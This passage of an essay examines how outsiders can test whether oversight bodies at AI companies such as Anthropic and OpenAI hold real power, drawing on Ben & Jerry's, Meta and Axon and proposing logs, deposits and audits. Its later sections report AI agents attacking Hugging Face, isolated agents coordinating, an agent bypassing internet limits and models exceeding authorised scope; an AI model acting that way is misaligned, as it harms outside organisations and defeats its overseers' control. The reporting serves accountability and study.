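Employees could use the same power to defend an oversight body. If Anthropic's trustees blocked a release and the founders moved to abolish the Trust, several hundred engineers could refuse to work on the model until the founders backed down. To judge how strong the Trust is, outsiders should therefore read the charter and also ask whom the staff would follow in a dispute.

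OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did not remove this pressure, since no agreement with a state can make engineers stay. Fried and Reiter think the Foundation's directors may hesitate to slow a project if its engineers could take the work to a rival or start their own company. They add that whoever chose the present directors presumably expected them to behave differently from those of 2023. So a body that loses a dispute can keep all its formal powers but have new members who are much less likely to use them.

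### Ben & Jerry's and the factory that stayed open

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To win over the ice cream company's board, it agreed that the subsidiary would keep a board of eleven, with nine independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that damaged the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the other two directors and the chief executive, and it controlled finance and operations.

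Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, points out that the merger agreement did not specify how to settle conflicts between these responsibilities. Such conflicts were almost certain because most decisions that matter to a social mission also cost or earn money.

In 2008, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that the local economy depended on. Ben & Jerry's independent directors objected that the closure would go against the company's social mission, and Unilever dropped the plan. If this account is accurate, the directors overruled management on an operational question.

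However, the account comes from the complaint that the directors filed when they sued Unilever in 2022, fourteen years after the event. They had good reason to stress that Unilever had once respected their authority, and Unilever may have had other reasons to keep the factory. The argument over the factory was the strongest evidence of the directors' power, but it was private. During those years, the public mostly saw the company name flavours after progressive causes, which cost Unilever little and may have helped sales.

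### The decision on Israel

In July 2021, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967. Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and his sales area included land in those territories. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it ran out at the end of 2022. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids a company to sell in Israel while refusing customers in the territories, so carrying out the decision would have meant leaving Israel.

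Management's resistance began with the announcement itself. The Unilever-appointed chief executive had a sentence added saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had not agreed to this and told NBC so. They had the right to make decisions about the brand, but its website staff worked for the chief executive.

American politicians condemned the decision, and at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for buying into companies and pressing for changes, told Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott, and later joined Unilever's board. In June 2022, six months before the licence was due to expire, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the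 brand.

The independent directors sued to undo the transfer, but a judge refused to block it while the case went on. The two sides settled that December. According to parts of the agreement made public in later court filings, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights organisations and, after an amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years to Palestinian almond farmers. In 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken these promises and blocked the company's posts about Israel. Unilever denied the claims.

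Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum set a nine-year limit on service on Ben & Jerry's board and counted the years directors had already served, which made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned when Magnum required them to sign its code of conduct, leaving only Magnum's two appointees. Early in 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

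A few months before the spin-off, van den Hoek concluded that control of board seats was "surprisingly resilient" and protected the social mission much better than written promises did. That was a fair reading of the first 25 years. But Magnum then emptied the seats by changing the bylaws, which suggests that the directors had also depended on having an owner who was unwilling to try this. If the court rules that Magnum had no right to make the changes, van den Hoek's conclusion will look stronger.

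### Did the guardians defeat their own mission?

Fried and Reiter claim that the guardians at both companies hurt investors and their own cause, which they call "double trouble". They base this on how each dispute ended. At Ben & Jerry's, Zinger went from holding a licence that could lapse to owning the business. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while most of the directors left and several safety-minded researchers eventually followed. Sutskever and Murati each founded a company, and Gioino notes that neither gave guardians the power to override investors. Their choice is telling because both had seen such guardians at work.

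The harm to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that its shares lost almost $10 billion in value within a very short period, but also that Unilever released disappointing results around the same time. According to the headline of the article they cite for the fall, the cause was rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, a period that included Unilever's unpopular attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The states' sales came to almost $1 billion by Gioino's count, or less than 1% of what Unilever was worth. The dispute led to years of litigation and cost Unilever money, but nobody has separated that cost from the losses caused by its other troubles.

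Whether the directors achieved the opposite of their aim also depends on what would have happened without them. Zinger would almost certainly have kept selling ice cream in the territories under an ordinary Unilever subsidiary. The directors failed to stop him and gave up the chance to refuse him a licence later, a real loss by their own standards. But he did not receive the English version of the trademark, and the farmers gained a promise worth at least $20 million. The outcome looks more like a failure with serious losses than the complete opposite of what the directors wanted.

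Some of the OpenAI researchers might have left anyway, as Anthropic's founders had done by early 2021 without a boardroom crisis. A safety-minded researcher may also do at least as much good at a new company as at an older one that ignores their concerns. Fried and Reiter's argument is stronger when applied to the directors, who had the power to restrain OpenAI and lost their seats by using it in a way they could not sustain.

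The sample is also tiny. If each of the three companies with such guardians had a 30% chance of a public breakdown, there would be about a 22% chance that at least two of them had one. The record is therefore compatible with most such companies avoiding a crisis. Counting companies also leaves out two decades of quieter decisions at Ben & Jerry's, including the one on the factory.

The comparison is least useful for judging how much harm guardians might prevent. An ice cream company's directors had little chance of averting billions of dollars in harm, so when their decision went badly, there was little benefit to offset the damage. An AI company's directors might one day stop a model that would have helped someone build a biological weapon, and one such success could outweigh several crises like the one in 2023. But directors who expect to face such a case should use their power carefully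 beforehand, because they may lose their seats over a badly handled dispute about something smaller.

### Binding rulings on single posts

Meta gave its Oversight Board a narrower power, and outsiders can watch the board use it. People who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the board, which publishes its rulings with reasons. Meta has to carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta has to respond to publicly but doesn't have to adopt. The board has overturned Meta's decisions in most of the cases it has ruled on.

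Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to remove a video but can only recommend that it suspend an account, as a case from Cambodia shows. In January 2023, the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up because it considered the speech newsworthy. The board ruled in June that Meta had to remove the video, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. Removing one video did the company little harm, whereas suspending a head of government shortly before an election could have put its business in the country at risk.

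In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. These decisions affected far more posts than the Oversight Board could review, and Meta did not need the board's consent for either of them. In April, the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and asked it to examine their effects on human rights, but Meta kept the new rules.

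The rulings are good evidence that the board has the power Meta says it has, but weak evidence that it could stop Meta from doing something important to the business. Releasing a frontier model is much more like changing a policy than removing a post. If an AI company lets an oversight body make binding decisions, outsiders should look first at which decisions the company has kept for itself.

### Nine resignations at Axon

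Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that could only advise it. In 2019, the company accepted the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In 2022, the board considered a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and a majority voted against it. That May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. About a week later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to put such drones in schools, though board members had asked him to hold back.

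Nine members resigned and published a joint statement explaining why. Smith paused the project at almost the same time, after several days of public criticism. The members' votes and pleas had not stopped the announcement, but their joint resignation helped make the plan too embarrassing to continue.

But they could do this only once. Axon later set up a different advisory council, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its body cameras with facial recognition. Some of the members who had advised against that technology in 2019 had left and could no longer object from inside. Outsiders had learned in 2022 that Axon followed its board's advice when it was willing to, but that Smith would go ahead without that advice on a project he cared about.

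### What the documents show about the Trust and OpenAI's committee

Fried and Reiter describe no case in which the Trust overruled Anthropic's management. They note that the company had gone without a public breakdown as of May 2026, but say they don't know why. The possible reasons they list include the company's youth, the people in charge, the Trust's limited power and the threat of a stockholder override. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy the structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

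Under the conditions set by the attorneys general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The officials also count all the committee's actions and decisions as safety and security issues. This should make it hard for management to argue that an objection falls outside the committee's responsibilities, a protection Ben & Jerry's directors lacked. But the conditions only set out what the committee may do, and Fried and Reiter describe no case where it stopped something management wanted.

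Both bodies may have won arguments in private, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's say they did in 2008. A company's announcements will not necessarily reveal such wins. When OpenAI paused training and shelved a release in 2026, for example, the committee might have insisted, or management might have reached the same decision alone.

### Making disputes visible

An oversight body could publish a log of its objections and what happened to them. The entries below are invented.

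| Management's plan | The body's objection | What happened | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model on 1 March | Tests for misuse were incomplete | Release on 12 April, after more tests | Six weeks of sales |
| Nominate a director who owned part of a supplier | Conflict of interest | Management chose someone else | Almost none |
| Halve the testing time for all future models | Too little time to find faults | Management went ahead | None |

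The entry on the delayed release is the best evidence that the oversight body has power, especially if the log also shows that management argued for the original date. Management's loss over the nominee proves little, because management could easily find another candidate. The body lost on testing time, but including that entry makes the rest of the log more believable, since a company that wanted to look restrained would have left it out.

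The body should publish the log itself, because management could leave out awkward entries. A six-month delay would protect most commercial secrets, and an outside auditor could compare the log with the minutes. The main danger is that managers would stop putting controversial plans in writing, or settle everything in conversation before the body could formally object, so the log should include objections to early drafts. Publishing it would reveal if a company ignores its oversight body, though a company that already listens would also lose some privacy.

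A duty to explain would suit bodies that can only advise. Meta has to reply to its Oversight Board's recommendations, which is how outsiders know that it refused to suspend Hun Sen. Anthropic could promise to publish its reasons within 60 days whenever management rejects the trustees' formal advice on safety. Lawyers can reduce such explanations to a few empty phrases, but outsiders would still learn that management had rejected the advice.

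Trustees could also use a power on a small matter before they need it in a crisis. They might insist on a two-week delay, demand a document management would rather withhold, or reject a director the founders like. They would learn whether the legal terms work and whether staff accept the decision. OpenAI's directors used their greatest power, removing the CEO, before they had a lasting successor or an explanation that employees would accept. Practice on smaller matters might have exposed those gaps.

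Outsiders should not read too much into small victories, because a company could stage them. The factory in Waterbury was a more serious test. The directors passed it, but they still could not enforce their decision about Israel.

When everything else fails, a member can resign and say why. A member who resigns gives up a seat and any further influence, so the resignation is more convincing than a complaint from someone who stays. The resignation statement is most informative when it names the decision, what the member advised and how management responded, because others can then check it. When several members resign together, as at Axon, it is harder to dismiss the resignations as the work of one difficult person. But the members most willing to resign are often the ones most willing to object, and the remaining members may replace them with quieter people.

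A company could agree in advance to publish any departing trustee's statement in full, removing only genuine security secrets. It could also require the trustees to fill the empty seat within three months, so that management would not gain from a vacancy. Neither promise would burden the company much if trustees left on good terms, but a company that expected them to leave in anger would have good reason to refuse.

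## Giving up time, revenue and wealth

A company can give up far more than a trustee who resigns in protest. It can hold back a finished model, turn away a customer or hand over shares. Such a sacrifice shows outsiders that somebody at the company puts some things above money. It shows them something about the oversight body only if that body caused it or could have forced it on an unwilling management.

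### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the month it announced the Trust. The policy said that if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place before going further. In a passage reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the company wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

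Williams and Freund (2026) explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that the promise had an exception from the start. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 exception was much broader, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. From then on the promise depended on what rivals did, although many people outside the company still thought it was unconditional.

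Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now lists the steps it will take regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

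Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to speed up AI research dramatically. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards and that its own safeguards are worse. Anthropic judges for itself whether either situation has arisen, and neither will arise in a close race with at least one careless competitor.

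In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification does not commit Anthropic to anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the statement that the company cannot follow its industry recommendations unilaterally.

### What the trustees could do about it

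The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The board could therefore have blocked the removal of the pause promise, but the trustees could only object. Seven weeks after the new version took effect, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust made up a majority of the board.

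Anthropic (2026) explained the change at length but did not mention the Trust or the board, so the announcement does not show whether the trustees agreed or argued against the change and lost. This was the biggest retreat from a safety commitment since the Trust began, and one published paragraph of the trustees' advice would have been more informative than most of their appointments.

The new policy did give the trustees one new power. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and explaining why it is going ahead. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Trust. But if the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve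 the report.

This is the closest thing to a veto the trustees have, and it covers the excuse a company in a race is most likely to use. However, management drafts the report, so it first decides whether the argument about rivals plays a "major role" in it. The board could also remove the requirement after merely consulting the trustees. The requirement would be much better evidence if Anthropic moved it into its charter, where the Trust's consent would be harder to avoid.

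In April 2026, version 3.2 also entitled the trustees to regular briefings and let them request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. These rights make the trustees more likely to know when to object, but do not determine what happens after they object.

### Honest revision or broken promise

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, made much the same argument to TIME.

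Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models exist. The research organisation RAND judges that no one can yet meet the strictest security standard Anthropic might have needed.

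Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, wrote in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. To meet the old security requirements in that time, the company would have had to stop development, potentially for years, or do something with a similar effect, which he thought would be a mistake. He also doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and said that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals. He had wanted the policy to push companies into building safeguards and to give regulators something to copy, and he credited the old version with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse.

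Readers who replied to him were often angry. One reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. A third commenter objected to the idea that careful companies must keep up with careless ones, arguing that a company that moves as fast as it can is no longer being careful. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and one reader complained that the discussion had ignored the family's financial interest.

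Williams and Freund were at first critical of the revision but came to favour it mildly. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an open revision to a promise that the company would break or explain away. The old thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached one. But they point out that a pause would have shown governments that Anthropic believed its own warnings, and that publishing a report that describes the risk as unacceptable while defending a release will not have the same effect.

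Their defence of the change is persuasive, but it also shows that the original promise was weak evidence of real governance. Anthropic pledged to pause in 2023, when the thresholds that would demand a large sacrifice were far away, and withdrew the pledge when they were perhaps two years off. A company with nominal oversight would have done the same, but a company with strong trustees might have too, if they had concluded that pausing alone was unwise. The withdrawal therefore does not show that the Trust is weak, but it does show that Anthropic kept its most important safety promise in a document that the trustees could not protect.

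### What OpenAI still promises

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI's ability to improve itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI still commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

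The framework has an exception much like the one Anthropic had. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. Before doing so, it must announce the change publicly and conclude that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival. A group of employees advises on whether safeguards are good enough, and management decides. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

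On paper, this gives the oversight body more power than the Trust has, especially since the attorneys general have separately confirmed that the committee can halt a release. But OpenAI can rewrite the framework, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company intended to (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

OpenAI has already applied the Critical level once, to the cybersecurity abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model on 1 September 2026. It began releasing the model two days later, with the most dangerous abilities reserved for a small group of testers. The rule may have worked as intended by forcing OpenAI to restrict the model first, or it may have been loose enough to let a planned release go ahead roughly on time. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether the committee asked for any restriction that management had not already offered.

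### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work. In July, a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it meant to deploy. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

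The next pause covered much more. On 20 September, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

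Anthropic also stopped some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month before that post, it had admitted that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

| Decision | What the company gave up | Other reasons to do the same |
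|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, and a later start for its largest run | Fear of a second attack, and legal claims over the first |
| OpenAI's September pause | Most advanced work involving tools, for an open-ended period | Embarrassment over the government websites, and a Senate inquiry |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A flagship release planned for October | Customers would not trust a model that exceeds its instructions |
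| Anthropic's August halt | Some training and outside tests, for several weeks | Liability to the organisations affected, and a listing less than three months away |

The press reports attribute OpenAI's decisions to the company rather than to its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic presented its halt as its own decision. The reasons in the table would probably have led both companies to act as they did without pressure from an oversight body, because a company whose software has just attacked another business has to find out why before it continues, whoever sits on its board.

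Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of companies with real oversight would pause after such an attack, as would 80% of those with nominal oversight. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a pause would raise an outsider's estimate that the oversight is real from 30% to 34%. Failing to pause would be much more informative. It would lower the estimate from 30% to about 10%, because only 5% of companies with real oversight would carry on, compared with 20% of those with nominal oversight.

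Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the most interesting of these decisions, because OpenAI seems to have given up the most by it. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Mowshowitz judged a month later that it was clearly the best model available and would stay so at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI therefore gave up the lead for a while, just as it was trying to raise money. If the committee's minutes showed that management had wanted to release the model with a warning, the decision would be the best evidence so far that OpenAI's oversight is real. Without the minutes, it shows only that somebody at OpenAI was willing to fall behind a rival for a few months.

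The August pauses were short. OpenAI's largest run resumed after ten days, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after disclosing its own halt. OpenAI made the end of its September pause depend on its own confidence in new safeguards. Mowshowitz expected a GPT-6.2, which suggests that work on a successor was under way by late October, but this doesn't show who decided that it was safe to continue. The decision to restart deserves as much attention as the decision to stop. By the time of a restart, public attention has faded and commercial pressure has grown, so an oversight body that has to approve it is more likely to face real resistance.

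A company could also slow down before anything went wrong, which would be harder to attribute to fear of lawsuits. Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to pace its progress. However, Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The prospectus also describes using AI to build better AI as the core of Anthropic's business, and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Trustees who asked for a slower pace would therefore be asking management to give up the plan it has just presented to investors.

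### Refusing the government

Anthropic could have avoided the cost of its dispute with the American government by giving way. The Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 and later wanted fewer limits on its use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its objections to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei announced the refusal himself in February 2026, the same week the company withdrew its promise to pause.

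The government then moved to restrict its business with Anthropic. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), drawing on the prospectus, reports that a ruling in August went largely in Anthropic's favour, but that an appeals court in September upheld a separate decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label can cost Anthropic far more than the contract, because firms that sell to the military may drop Claude to protect their own business.

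Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly. It took in $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), up from about $4.7 billion in the first. But revenue might have grown faster without the refusal, and Amodei couldn't have known in February how much the refusal would cost. A company that cared only about money would probably have accepted the department's terms, so the refusal is strong evidence about the intentions of Anthropic's leaders, and better evidence than any of the pauses.

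Outsiders still learn little about the Trust from it. Amodei did what he wanted, and nobody has shown that the trustees pressed him to do it or could have stopped him from agreeing to the department's terms. Outsiders could ask Anthropic whether a contract that relaxed those two limits would need the board's approval, and Anthropic could answer without revealing any secrets.

### Claude's late arrival

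Admirers of Anthropic often mention an older sacrifice, its delay in releasing Claude. The company trained the first version in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research and didn't release it until March 2023, about four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. CSET treated the delay as an installment cost, which fits because Anthropic kept losing potential customers for as long as it waited.

The delay probably hurt Anthropic a great deal, because ChatGPT became the best-known product. But Anthropic was also a small company, with about 40 employees in April 2022 according to Financial Express, and might have struggled to serve millions of users even if it had wanted to. The Trust did not exist until 2023, so the episode is evidence about the founders in 2022, before they had large revenues to protect, and not about the trustees.

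Anthropic makes a similar claim about products it has never built. In its prospectus, as quoted by The Straits Times, the company says it passed up "commercially attractive offerings", such as image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. Any company with too few chips has to choose between products, and Anthropic's choice to focus on writing and programming has been extremely profitable. An outsider should give the claim little weight unless a document shows that management wanted to build an image generator and someone stopped it.

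### Fortunes promised to charity

The founders' pledge is larger than any of these sacrifices. Head Topics describes it as 80% of their personal wealth, while The Straits Times, working from the filing, says 80% of their Anthropic shares. The two amounts are close as long as the shares are nearly all the founders own.

At the listing price of $83, the founders' 1.7 billion shares were worth about $141 billion, or somewhat less because some of the shares are still options. The founders would give away roughly $113 billion and keep $28 billion, which is about $4 billion each if they hold equal amounts. Giving away that much is strong evidence about their motives, even though American donors receive tax deductions.

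How firmly the pledge binds the founders depends on its terms. A signed agreement to give shares to a named charity is hard to withdraw from, because the charity may be able to sue. If the founders state only that they will dedicate shares to charitable causes, nobody has an obvious right to sue. They could make the pledge much firmer by transferring the shares now to a foundation they do not control.

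For now the founders still hold the shares, and the pledge changes their incentives less than one might expect. Suppose a long delay cut the share price by 10%. Each founder would lose about $400 million of the money they mean to keep, and the causes that founder supports would lose about $1.6 billion. A founder who cares deeply about those causes may mind the second loss more than the first. That founder could then have a charitable reason to hurry, since every week of extra sales could pay for more vaccines or safety research.

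The rules of Founder LLC give the founders another reason to keep their shares. The Straits Times reports that a founder who sells too many can lose their place in the LLC, and with it their vote on the company's affairs. If gifts count as sales, a founder who fulfilled the pledge early would give up power as well as money, which would make an early gift more impressive but less likely.

Anthropic has separately promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. That stock was worth about $55 billion when the company listed, and all the stockholders bear the cost because each owns a slightly smaller part of the company. According to Mowshowitz, the fund's shares will carry no votes. The fund may do an enormous amount of good, but it will have no power over what anyone at Anthropic does.

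A fixed yearly cash sum that management could not reduce would strengthen the Trust by letting the trustees pay for lawyers and technical advisers without asking management. Letting the trustees run the $55 billion fund would also do this, but it would give them a financial reason to care about the share price, and Anthropic chose them because they had no financial stake.

### A deposit that is too small

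Patell and Guest proposed that states place refundable deposits in escrow with a neutral third party. A similar deposit would attach a financial cost to overruling the trustees, but frontier companies now earn so much that even a deposit that looks large may be far too small.

The figures in this example are invented. A company puts $2 billion in escrow and agrees to forfeit the money if it releases a model without its trustees' written consent. The trustees want ten more weeks of tests. Each week of delay costs the company $400 million in profit, so it would gain $4 billion by releasing the model at once. Even if it were certain to lose the deposit, it would still be $2 billion better off.

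In practice the company might hope to get the money back. Let F be the deposit, q the chance that the company really loses it, w the profit from each week of earlier release and T the length of the delay in weeks. The deposit deters a breach only if

q × F > w × T

If the company's lawyers see a 40% chance of recovering the money, q is 60% and the expected loss is $1.2 billion. The deposit would then hold the company back only for a delay of less than three weeks. To hold it back for the full ten weeks, the deposit would have to exceed $6.7 billion.

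A frontier company could afford that. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* puts Anthropic's cash at $112.4 billion at the end of June 2026. A company that obeyed its trustees would get the deposit back and lose only the difference between what the money earned in escrow and what it could have earned elsewhere. If that difference were three percentage points, $6.7 billion in escrow would cost about $200 million a year. A company that disobeyed its trustees would lose the whole deposit, so the commitment would cost it far more, as Spence's condition requires.

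A single forfeit also gives the company no reason to withdraw the model once it has released it and lost the money. It would be better for the company to forfeit a set amount, perhaps $700 million, for each week the model stays on sale without consent. If the chance that it has to pay is 60%, its expected loss is $420 million a week, slightly more than it earns by keeping the model on sale.

A forfeit that is too small may be worse than none. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as payment for a service. A company that forfeits $2 billion might similarly present the payment as the proper price of overruling its trustees.

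A forfeited deposit should go to someone the company would not choose to support, since losing it to a favourite charity would be a weak penalty. The trigger for forfeiture must also be easy to verify. An escrow agent can check whether the trustees signed a document before a model went on sale, but can't judge whether the model was safe. If management decided whether it had broken its own promise, the deposit would be evidence of its good intentions but would add nothing to the trustees' power.

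### Executive pay and written consent

Trustees could also decide each year how much of the top managers' bonuses to release, based on whether management had given them accurate information and followed their advice. Fried and Reiter argue that benefit to humanity is too vague a goal to base pay on. Relying on the judgement of informed trustees would partly avoid that problem, much as a school can assess a teacher without a formula for good teaching.

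For Anthropic's founders, though, pay is trivial next to what they own. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, most of it in shares and options, according to The Straits Times. If the founders hold equal stakes, his is worth about $20 billion, so losing a year's pay would hurt him about as much as a 0.1% fall in the share price. The measure would work better on executives who joined later and own much less. But it would also give them a reason to want lenient trustees, and Anthropic's management has to be consulted about who becomes a trustee.

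The simplest measure would be to forbid any release without the oversight body's written consent. Williams and Freund suggest something similar, that Anthropic promise that its board will sign off on every model above a certain level of capability. They expect the company would give up fairly little by doing so. If the Trust also had to sign off, its power would no longer depend on replacing directors one at a time.

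For such a rule to have any force, the trustees' silence would have to count as refusal. Otherwise management could send them 400 pages on a Friday and release the model on Monday, before they had time to review it. The rule should also cover models that a company uses only internally, since these can do damage before any customer sees them. Above all, the rule would have to be in a document that management and its allies could not amend without anyone else's consent.

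Trustees could delay for bad reasons, or sign everything because they did not understand the tests. A 30-day deadline with one possible extension would limit delays, and requiring written reasons would expose some of the uninformed approvals. An honest company would lose a few weeks a year, while one that intended to overrule its trustees would have to breach its own legal documents, and the missing signature would prove the breach.

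## Letting outsiders inspect and staff speak

A missing signature proves a breach only to someone who can check the records. The company holds the consent forms, the board's minutes and the first drafts of release plans. Outsiders can learn what is in them if the company lets an inspector read them or if an employee reveals it.

### What an inspector needs

If management asks a law professor to confirm that the trustees met four times last year, she can do so without learning whether they ever changed a decision. To find that out, she has to choose her own questions, see the records and interview the people involved. Otherwise, management could show her only favorable evidence. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay written before the 2024 American election, Miles Brundage warned that a laboratory might deceptively choose which model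 its auditors see. He also mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars polluted less when their software detected an emissions test.

Outside inspectors must also be free to publish their findings. If management can block a report, only favourable ones will appear. Blocking a report is harder if the company has announced the inspection and a publication date in advance, because readers will notice when nothing appears.

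An outside inspector's pay should not depend on her verdict. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for some factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

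Someone also has to respond to the professor's report. If she finds that the trustees received a safety warning two days after the release it concerned, publishing that finding may embarrass the company only briefly. The finding is more useful if the board must reply publicly by a fixed date, or if the trustees can delay the next release until management fixes the problem.

### Auditing the governance as well as the model

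Most outside inspection of AI companies has dealt with their models. On 26 August 2026, the nonprofits METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published reports on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A company that wanted only to protect its image would have preferred to give the only account of the attack.

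METR described its work as investigating the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, which is different from auditing OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A governance auditor would ask when the committee learned of the attack, whether anyone had warned it beforehand that agents might escape, and who decided on the pause that followed. The auditor should also state who selected the logs and whether OpenAI could remove passages from the draft, since even an accurate report can mislead if the company picked the evidence.

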